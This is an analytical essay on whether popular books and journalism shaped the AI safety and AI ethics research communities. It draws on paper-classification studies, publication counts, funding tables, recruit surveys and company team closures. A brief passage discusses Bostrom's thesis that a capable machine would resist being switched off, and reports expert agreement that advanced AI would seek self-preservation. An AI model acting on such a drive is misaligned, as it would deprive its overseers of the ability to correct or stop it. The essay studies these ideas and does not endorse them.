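Disengagement therefore accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring can't distinguish refusal from a lack of relevance. A paper on making image classifiers train faster under attack has little reason to discuss discrimination, yet it gets the same scores as one whose author avoids the subject on purpose. The figure does show that open quarrels are very rare in the research literature. Someone who knew the two communities only from 2023 press coverage would probably have guessed many more than 32.

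The scores themselves are moderately reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and reported Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement beyond luck, so if two coders agree on 80% of papers and would agree on 60% by luck, kappa is 0.5. When the human coders first compared their scores with the model's, kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons for the scores they disagreed with and changed their scores when they found those reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are not independent checks, because the coders had already seen the model's reasons.

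The model may also have missed some papers. The hand-checked sample included every paper the model first placed in one of the three rare groups, but only 100 of the more than 3,300 it classified as disengaged. If 1% of those 3,300 belonged in other groups, that would be over 30 papers, about as many as in the whole confrontation group.

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (26 papers against 6). The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it may partly reflect where each community argues. The ethics conferences accept essays by philosophers and social scientists, whose job is to criticise. Safety researchers who want to attack AI ethics can do it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, which the study didn't cover. Forty percent of safety papers mentioned the other field at least once, compared with 25% of ethics papers, but most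 of these mentions were superficial.

### Where the two fields meet

Bridging papers cluster around value alignment. About a quarter deal with reward models or similar ways for a system to learn what people want, and about 30% deal with moral reasoning, compared with about 10% each among disengaged papers. More than a third of confrontational papers also address reward learning. A typical bridging paper applies a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a chatbot should follow, while a typical confrontational paper argues that conflicting values cannot be combined into a single target.

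Russell and Christian identify the same common ground, and readers of their books would recognise both sides of that argument. But researchers may have got there without the books, since anyone who wondered whose preferences companies were training their models on would have arrived at the same question.

By contrast, none of the 59 bridging papers addresses robustness against attacks. About twelve would if they covered it as often as disengaged papers do. The best earlier examples of overlap, Google's photo labels and the face programs in *Gender Shades*, do involve robustness, but *Gender Shades* would probably not count as bridging under this scoring because it doesn't discuss AI safety as a field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found ethics papers on how fairness breaks down when conditions change, which is a robustness problem, though not labeled as one. Researchers can share a technical problem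 for years without mentioning each other's communities, and a study of explicit engagement will miss this overlap.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, label the topics in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. One label, for critical examination of how people describe AI, applied to 14 of the 59 bridging papers and 9 of the 32 confrontational ones, but to only 3 of the 72 in the coexistence group. No human checked these labels independently. Still, in about a quarter of the papers that take on the other field directly, researchers argue about stories and concepts as well as methods, so popular accounts may well provide some of what they argue over.

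### The growth of safety papers after 2023

Roytburg and Miller chart the growth of the safety and ethics literatures from 2020 to 2025. Silva and Oduro counted papers at ten conferences over the same years. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when they made up 6.4% of all accepted papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the full period, or from about 4.6% of accepted papers to 6.0%.

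While safety research boomed, ethics research grew a little faster than these conferences did as a whole. The argument about distraction could still be partly right, since some students who chose safety in 2024 might otherwise have chosen fairness. About two thirds of ethics papers appeared at the general conferences on machine learning and language, so ethics researchers had not retreated to their own meetings. Safety researchers mostly stayed away from the three ethics conferences, where only 63 of 2,182 safety papers appeared.

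The papers differ in content as much as in venue. According to Silva and Oduro, 78% of ethics papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 11% of safety papers. Eight safety papers mention race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this contrast comes from their definitions, which classify most papers about social bias in language models as ethics.

The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, and most papers accepted in 2024 would have been written after both the release of ChatGPT and the extinction warnings. The papers' topics help a little to show which had more influence. Interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), attacks that test a model's defences, and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. Scheming, control, dangerous abilities and biological risk together account for 28 papers in six years. If the warnings had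 been the main cause, there should have been more work on the dangers they described. Most of the growth was in research useful to anyone selling a chatbot, which points to ChatGPT. However, some people work on interpretability because they fear extinction, and they may not mention that motive in an abstract.

### Looking for the books in the footnotes

Counting citations would connect popular accounts with the two literatures more directly, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often safety papers and ethics papers cite *Superintelligence*, "Machine Bias", *Weapons of Math Destruction* and *The Alignment Problem*. The totals that are easy to find are of little use. Academic Influence's *Nick Bostrom* lists 611 citations for *Superintelligence* but doesn't date them or divide them by field. Rankless' *Cathy O'Neil* lists about 2,500 citations for her, but it also classifies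 her under surgery and includes testicular diseases among her topics, so the total probably combines the work of several people.

*Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of 692 papers on AI bias, has a better method. It counts each paper's total citations and, separately, its citations from other papers in the collection. The second number is a better guide to what a field relies on. Researchers could similarly count, year by year, how often the safety and ethics papers already in these datasets cite each of the four popular works. If 8% of safety papers and 1% of ethics papers cited *Superintelligence*, it would be fair to call it the safety community's book. If the two groups cited *The Alignment Problem* about equally often, that would be better evidence of a shared readership than the praise it got from both sides.

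Laufer and colleagues offer partial evidence of the separation. They grouped the papers from the first four years of the main fairness conference, together with everything that cited them or that they cited, into clusters with many citations in common. They used two databases because both were incomplete. The ten largest clusters cover subjects such as explainability, bias in computer vision, privacy, recommender systems and racial disparities, but none is about AI safety. Up to 2021, then, fairness conference papers and AI safety papers didn't cite each other enough to form a cluster of that size, although Russell's book had been out for two years and Christian's for one.

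A count would still treat every citation alike, as a sign of influence. Crawford and Calo cited *Superintelligence* as an example of what was distracting people, and Amodei and colleagues cited it as the kind of discussion they wanted to move away from. The 2023 pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose authors promptly disowned the letter. Thieser and her colleague considered using citations for their map but decided against it, partly because co-authoring a paper is a much clearer sign of a connection than citing one.

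In their study, Roytburg and Miller cite *Superintelligence* to explain where AI safety came from, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Yudkowsky's view that current methods lead to extinction. Neither book affects their calculations. By contrast, a fairness paper that runs a new method on ProPublica's court records depends on those records, because its results would be different without them. Counting uses of that kind takes longer than counting citations, but it measures dependence much better.

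The 163 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found outside the disengaged group would be the most manageable place to begin. Within a few days, one person could read every reference to a popular work in them and note whether the paper borrows an idea, rejects one or cites the work only to introduce its topic. This would still miss the influence of books that brought researchers into the field but that they never cited.

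### The missing comparison

*Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and "Machine Bias" and *Weapons of Math Destruction* in 2016. Data that start in 2018 or 2020 describe the communities only afterwards, so they can't show whether these popular accounts caused the separation or whether it is as old as the communities. *The Alignment Problem* came out in October 2020, within the period that Roytburg and Miller cover, but they pooled six years of papers into one network. Recalculating homophily for each year would show whether collaboration between the communities increased after Christian's book or decreased after the quarrels of 2023.

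Two older studies do reach back far enough. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched publication databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 and found a marked increase in research from 2015. That timing fits Bostrom's book very well, but the subjects fit less well. Most of the growth came from interpretability, and Juric and colleagues attributed the growth of the busiest subjects to practical applications such as medicine and transport. Reward hacking and interruptibility, the topics closest to Bostrom's worries, had few papers. Value alignment is the best evidence for the book's influence, since it rose suddenly from near obscurity.

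They also found that research on AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003 and surged from 2010, before any of these popular accounts appeared. They draw the field's boundaries differently again, counting fairness as a branch of technical safety. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) looked for ethical terms in the titles of papers at leading conferences from 1981 to 2017. It cites ProPublica's "Machine Bias", but its data end only a year after that story was published, too soon to show most effects on published research.

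Neither study compares its subject with the rest of machine learning, which was growing quickly at the same time. A proper test would need that comparison. In its simplest form it is

excess growth = (S₁ / S₀) / (C₁ / C₀),

where S₀ and S₁ are the yearly numbers of safety papers before and after the book, and C₀ and C₁ are the same for a subject that gained just as much from deep learning but had no best-seller, perhaps machine translation. If safety papers rose from 20 a year to 60 while translation papers rose from 100 to 200, safety would have tripled while translation doubled, and the excess would be a factor of 1.5. This only works if the two subjects would otherwise have grown at the same rate, so it would be wise to check that they did so before 2014 and to try several comparison subjects.

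Even a clear excess of papers after the book couldn't be attributed to the book alone, because Musk's grants, the founding of OpenAI and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" all followed within two years, and each could have led to papers. Timing might not separate their effects either. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which catalogues 323 events since 2005, found that money and research attention seldom moved together and that one tended to follow the other by years.

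The choice of search terms could also produce a false effect. Researchers at MIRI were still calling their subject "Friendly AI" in 2013 and began to write about "alignment" in 2014, the year of Bostrom's book. A search for "alignment" would show a new field appearing when the book came out, even though some of the same people had only renamed their work. A study would need to apply one definition to every year and include preprints and blog posts, because conference papers alone would miss much of the early work.

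The effect of *Superintelligence* is hard to measure mainly because there were so few papers when it came out. With only a handful of researchers at MIRI and FHI, one productive summer could double the count. The fairness workshop hadn't met yet, so there were hardly any links between the communities for the book to break.

The influence of "Machine Bias" would be easier to test, because researchers were already publishing on fairness in 2016, preprints carry exact dates, and the story had a specific subject. Someone could count papers on conflicts between definitions of fairness in each month before and after May 2016, and compare them with papers on other fairness questions. Both groups shared the same conferences, funders and general excitement about AI, but only the first group addressed the Florida court records behind the story.

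## Where the money went and how people entered the work

Research papers seldom record who paid for the work or why its author took up the subject, so funders' records and surveys of recruits are better evidence. Funding figures for AI safety go back to 2014, the year *Superintelligence* came out.

### Money for AI safety

No single source covers the whole period, so the table joins several counts that measure different things.

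| Year | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by organisations that explicitly aim to reduce existential risk from superintelligence |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | The same |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | The same |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Effective altruist grants for AI safety |
| 2023 | $46 million | Open Philanthropy's published AI safety grants |
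| 2024 | $168 million | Open Philanthropy's own total for technical safety, security and building up the field |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | The same |

The first few rows show that spending nearly doubled in the year after Bostrom's book came out and doubled again in 2016, and Farquhar dates the field's growth from the book's publication. This seems to support Bostrom's influence, but little of the increase in 2015 came from Musk's gift. MIRI accounted for about $0.7 million of the extra $1.5 million, and safety researchers at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI accounted for another $0.7 million. The gift paid for the new Oxford and Cambridge centre, which spent only about $0.13 million. Farquhar counted money when researchers spent it and assumed that the other grantees spent nothing until 2016. The competition's grants made up roughly a third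 of that year's total.

Farquhar also estimated the cost of each company researcher at $300,000 a year, so measured spending rose whenever someone left a non-profit for DeepMind, even if nobody new had joined the field. The underlying figures list about $170,000 for "AI Ethics" in 2016, but none of the projects under that heading dealt with fairness between groups.

The jump from 2023 to 2024 is mostly due to a change in sources. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post that adds up published grants, put Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving in 2024 at $63.6 million, while the funder reports $168 million. The funder includes security and field-building in its total, and its public database is incomplete. If the 2023 figure is too low by the same proportion, the true amount for that year was about $120 million, and giving rose by about 40% in 2024 instead of nearly quadrupling.

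A single donor can also distort the series. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, more than the four main AI safety funds together had given to the subject by the end of 2023. The post leaves this donation out of its chart. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* also attributes several donations that MIRI received in 2017 to people who had grown rich from that year's cryptocurrency prices. Some of those donors may have read Bostrom or Yudkowsky, but they had so much to give that year because prices had risen.

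The largest growth came much later. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. The head of this grantmaking attributes the urgency to rapid progress in AI, software that writes code on its own, the companies' fast-growing revenue and personal experience of using AI every day. The funder also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money, and it mentions no book or article in either explanation.

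This is stronger evidence against the rival books of 2025 than against *Superintelligence*, because a book that helped persuade someone in 2014 wouldn't appear in a list of reasons for moving faster in 2026. Luke Muehlhauser, who had commented on Bostrom's manuscript, still works at Coefficient Giving, and the post credits him and two colleagues with focusing on these problems years before most people did.

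Other funders are growing too. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists eleven of them, with totals of roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many of the entries are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effect on young people, so some of the money counted as safety funding may go to a present harm, the effect on young people.

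### Money for AI ethics

No one has produced a comparable series for AI ethics, partly because its funders did not treat it as a separate subject. Ford Foundation's *Technology and Society* (2021) lists an annual programme budget of $14 million, 118 grantees and a separate $50 million fund for 2020 to 2022, but the programme covered the internet and digital technology in general, not just AI. At MacArthur, Sears and Castleberry recall in *Oversight to Advance a People-Centered Future with AI* that when their programme set its first strategy in 2020, the people studying AI's social effects "did not identify as a field". They now describe the field as "emerging, if fragile". The 2020 strategy came four years after "Machine Bias" and two years after the fairness conference began, so a famous story and an annual meeting had not yet given these people a common identity, at least in the view of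 one of their main funders.

The foundations' joint commitments are larger but even broader. Ten foundations promised more than $200 million in November 2023. In October 2025, MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a second pledge by ten foundations, to be spent over five years. Six foundations made both pledges, judging by the list in Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*.

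The second pledge comes to about $100 million a year for five areas: democracy, education, culture, work and security. "Security" includes driverless cars and automated credit decisions, so the foundations group unreliable machines with unfair mortgage algorithms, much as Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in their early chapter. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest*, grants from its existing programme count towards its share, so adding that programme's budget to the pledge would count those grants twice.

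The organisations central to AI ethics have received much less. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists the first awards from the pooled part of the fund. The AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru's DAIR each got $500,000, as did a group that trains journalists and another that advises colleges. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was 320 times that amount. Humanity AI also gave $3 million to a programme to hold discussions about AI in public libraries and set aside $10 million for an open competition.

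An even looser definition of AI ethics would make the gap look smaller. Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) reports $75 million in grants that year for AI with a public purpose. Two of the recipients use AI to advise small farmers and to plan medical aid after disasters. Such grants may be worthwhile, but they pay for using AI, so they shouldn't count as funding for AI ethics.

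Government money is hard to assign to just one of the two communities. Britain promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models on 24 April 2023, a month after the pause letter and five weeks before the extinction statement. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, whose published remit included bias until 2025, so its budget would count towards both communities until then and only one afterwards. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Amazon each promised $10 million in 2019 for research on fairness in AI. The foundation's later programme on AI safety was worth the same total, $20 million, of which Open Philanthropy paid $5 million.

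Another reason philanthropy is a poor guide to the size of AI ethics is that funders' totals don't include professors' salaries. Silva and Oduro counted almost as many ethics papers as safety papers in 2025, although philanthropists gave several times as much to safety, so universities and ordinary research budgets must have paid for much of the ethics work.

### Whether one community's gain was the other's loss

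Philanthropic funding for both AI safety and AI ethics grew after ChatGPT's release. Funding for safety grew much faster, so the share that went to ethics almost certainly fell. Whether AI ethics lost money it would otherwise have received depends on where the safety money came from.

AI safety and fairness research had different main donors. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who had never been large funders of fairness research. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* puts contributions from other donors at over $200 million that year, across all the causes it supports. Ford and MacArthur increased their commitments on AI during the years when safety funding rose fastest. A donor moving from fairness research to safety would be good evidence for the distraction argument, but the public records don't show a major donor doing so.

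If AI safety drew money away from other causes, those that share its donors would probably lose money first. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, looked for such a loss within effective altruism and at first concluded that AI was displacing global health. Readers then pointed to missing grants. One noted that GiveWell expected to give $350 million that year, far more than the analysis had assumed, and another that Open Philanthropy's database might lack up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Jacco withdrew the conclusion. If displacement is this hard to find among charities that share donors, there is little reason to assume it between two communities with separate donors.

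The reasons funders gave also suggest that popular accounts did not drive their grants. The announcement of the first Humanity AI awards cites Pew Research Center surveys on public concern about AI, including a finding that 55% of American adults wanted more control over how it is used in their lives. Journalism may have contributed to that concern, but so did people's own use of AI products. The 2015 grant competition is still the only case of large funding in which someone involved named a popular book as part of the donor's motive.

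### How recruits first heard of the ideas

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the most detailed evidence about how people entered the work, a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. The survey covered people doing or considering work to protect the long-term future, many of them on AI. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whose careers it or its advisers thought especially promising, and 217 answered, usually taking two or three hours. The respondents were an unusual group. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 61% had studied at one of fifteen top-ranked universities, and 68% had studied science, engineering or mathematics.

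The survey asked how people had first come across effective altruism or related ideas, including Bostrom's work on existential risk and the rationalist writing around Yudkowsky. The median respondent was 20 at the time, and the median year was 2015. Rose sorted the stories by hand and allowed up to three sources for each person. The most common source was a friend, partner or relative, who played the main part in about a quarter of cases. Someone the respondent knew played at least some part in 79 of 217 cases (36%). No one appeared as the introducer more than twice, so the introductions were spread across many people.

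Popular writing introduced fewer people to the work than its reputation suggests. Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why, which published an essay on superintelligence, introduced about half as many people as Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity. Some of the blog's readers came through a different post, on choosing a career. A class at school or university introduced about 4%, and Bostrom's writing introduced fewer, at most eight people. Rose was surprised, having expected Urban to introduce fewer people and Bostrom more.

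When a person and a book both played a part, the sorting rules could favour either one. If a friend mentioned Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story and the respondent then read all of it, Rose credited the story. If the friend had read *Superintelligence* and spent several evenings explaining it, Rose would credit the friend, and Bostrom's part would go unrecorded. A best-seller's argument can therefore spread through conversation and leave almost no trace in a survey of first contacts. The survey also covered a whole family of ideas, so if someone first heard of effective altruism through a charity for the poor and turned to AI only after reading Bostrom, the charity would get the credit.

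### What mattered later

Books did better when the survey asked what had most increased people's positive effect on the world. The works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer all ranked near the top by several measures, alongside organisations such as 80,000 Hours and the Future of Humanity Institute. Few people had discovered these ideas through Bostrom, as one might expect with a long and difficult book, but many who were already interested credited his writing for what they did next.

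Books and other writing got more credit when survey respondents rated a list of influences than when they named their own. Rating a list of 34, respondents gave organisations 60 to 70% of the credit, books and other writing 20 to 30%, and meeting groups and forums the rest. Earlier, 217 people had named four things of their own choice, giving 867 answers in total. Only about 38% of those answers fell into one of these categories or named a specific person. Writing made up about 15% of that 38%, which is roughly 6% of all answers, or about 50. Most of the other answers were things such as family, temperament or effective altruism in general.

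Prompting may explain part of the difference. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second among the 34 influences when the form listed it, but thirteenth or fifteenth when people had to recall it unprompted. The survey wasn't anonymous, and many respondents might one day want a grant. Of the 50 people whose answers Rose checked closely, about one in five contradicted themselves, preferring an influence from the list to one they had already called more important. Someone who remembers reading *Superintelligence* five years earlier may also credit it with a gradual change of mind, because a book is easier to remember than a dozen conversations.

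Selection is a more serious problem. Rose calls the results "primarily data about success stories". The survey left out people who read *Superintelligence* and found it absurd, as well as those who worried for a while and then chose another career. Without them, nobody can calculate how likely the book was to change a reader's career. The survey also ended less than two months after *The Alignment Problem* came out, and most of the influences it recorded date from 2015 to 2018, so it provides no evidence about Christian's readers or the headlines of 2023.

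An experiment avoids both selection by outcome and faulty memory. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI researchers and engineers to rate nine statements about AI's risks before and after reading a short text. They were randomly assigned to read Stuart Russell on the difficulty of alignment, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The texts were also only a few pages long, so the results may not apply to whole books.

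Field also found that ten years after *Superintelligence* came out, 63% of these experts had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The thesis is central to Bostrom's argument that a capable machine would resist being switched off. Some of the experts may have known the idea without the term, since 51% agreed that advanced systems would develop a drive to preserve themselves. Still, most of the people building AI were unfamiliar with the vocabulary of a book that millions had heard about. Experts who knew the term tended to worry more about catastrophe. Field suggests that unfamiliarity makes people sceptical, but worried people also have more reason to read about the subject.

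### Groups, forums and prizes

The survey's respondents gave organisations more credit than books, and critics of AI safety reached a similar view in a different way. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how what they call an "epistemic community", a group of people who share values and a way of producing knowledge, sustains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI's progress, research papers and prize competitions. The study appeared in the same issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's essay on the TESCREAL ideologies. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix interviewed Ahmed, Torres and the issue's editors, who argue that the industry's wealth limits what computer scientists can say about it.

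Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary student who wants to use her technical skills ethically. She joins a student group, reads "books like Superintelligence" there, follows the debates on a forum, and eventually takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forum. She finds the group first, and the group gives her the book. The survey's respondents described much the same order, as did the Stanford club that gave away copies of *Superintelligence*.

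The four practices also reinforce one another. A forecast that powerful AI is near gives a student a reason to change careers, an adviser points her to open problems, and a prize pays her for an answer, which she posts on the forum where other students will read it. Someone who encounters any one of these practices can find the others through it. This explains how a book could keep bringing people into the field years after its reviews appeared, and why it is hard to say how many of them came because of the book itself. One funder, Open Philanthropy, also paid for much of this advice and many of these groups, and then ran the survey in which recruits credited them.

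This community was largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers escaped some of academia's bad habits but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Working outside universities also gave recruits fewer chances to meet people in AI ethics, who mostly worked in universities and published at academic conferences. Where each community trained its newcomers may therefore explain more of the separation in the co-authorship data than what those newcomers had read. Ahmed and colleagues can't test this because they deliberately left AI ethics out of their study.

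Nobody seems to have asked a large group of AI ethics researchers how they came to the subject, and the individual accounts differ. Gebru credits ProPublica's story "Machine Bias" with making her question her own data, while Cathy O'Neil was already working on unfair models before she wrote her popular book. A survey of everyone who has published at the fairness conference would be easy enough to run, and it wouldn't depend on a funder's opinion of whose career was promising. It would still miss people who read "Machine Bias" and went into law or local politics.

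### Jobs at the companies

Very few people did technical safety work at first. Farquhar estimated that at the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 600 technical researchers and 500 people in policy and other work, up from about 400 people in total in 2022. Those figures are probably too low now, because Coefficient Giving alone has almost tripled its spending on the field since then. Coefficient Giving employs about 70 people on AI safety, ten times the number of researchers MIRI had in 2016.

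Company ethics teams shrank just as safety began to attract more attention. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Two months later Elon Musk bought Twitter and dismissed nearly all of the group that studied bias in its algorithms. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had employed about 30 people in 2020. If each of those 30 people cost as much as Farquhar's company researchers, the team cost about $9 million a year, almost two thirds of the annual budget of Ford's technology programme. Foundation records don't include that money, so the published totals for AI ethics rose while some of the field's best-paid jobs disappeared.

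Musk paid for the first large safety grants and also dismissed an ethics team at Twitter. This is weaker evidence for the distraction argument than it seems, because he dismissed about half of Twitter's staff in the same week, and Microsoft and Meta were cutting thousands of jobs too. Microsoft's team also faced commercial pressure. Platformer reported that in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, an executive told the team that Satya Nadella and his technology chief wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Microsoft dismissed the people whose job was to find unfair algorithms in its own products, even though Nadella admired *The Alignment Problem*.

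Safety teams weren't secure either. In July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. That December, OpenAI added $10 million in grants for outside researchers. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and *Fortune* reported that OpenAI never gave the team the computing power it had promised.

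The team's name combined "alignment" with "superintelligence", the word Bostrom's title had made familiar, but OpenAI didn't credit his book with the decision. No company cited a book or a news story as its reason for closing a team. Microsoft's ethics staff and OpenAI's safety staff worked on different problems, and both lost out at companies rushing to sell the same kind of product. OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned. He said he was leaving partly to publish more freely. Brundage had reviewed *Superintelligence* nine years earlier.
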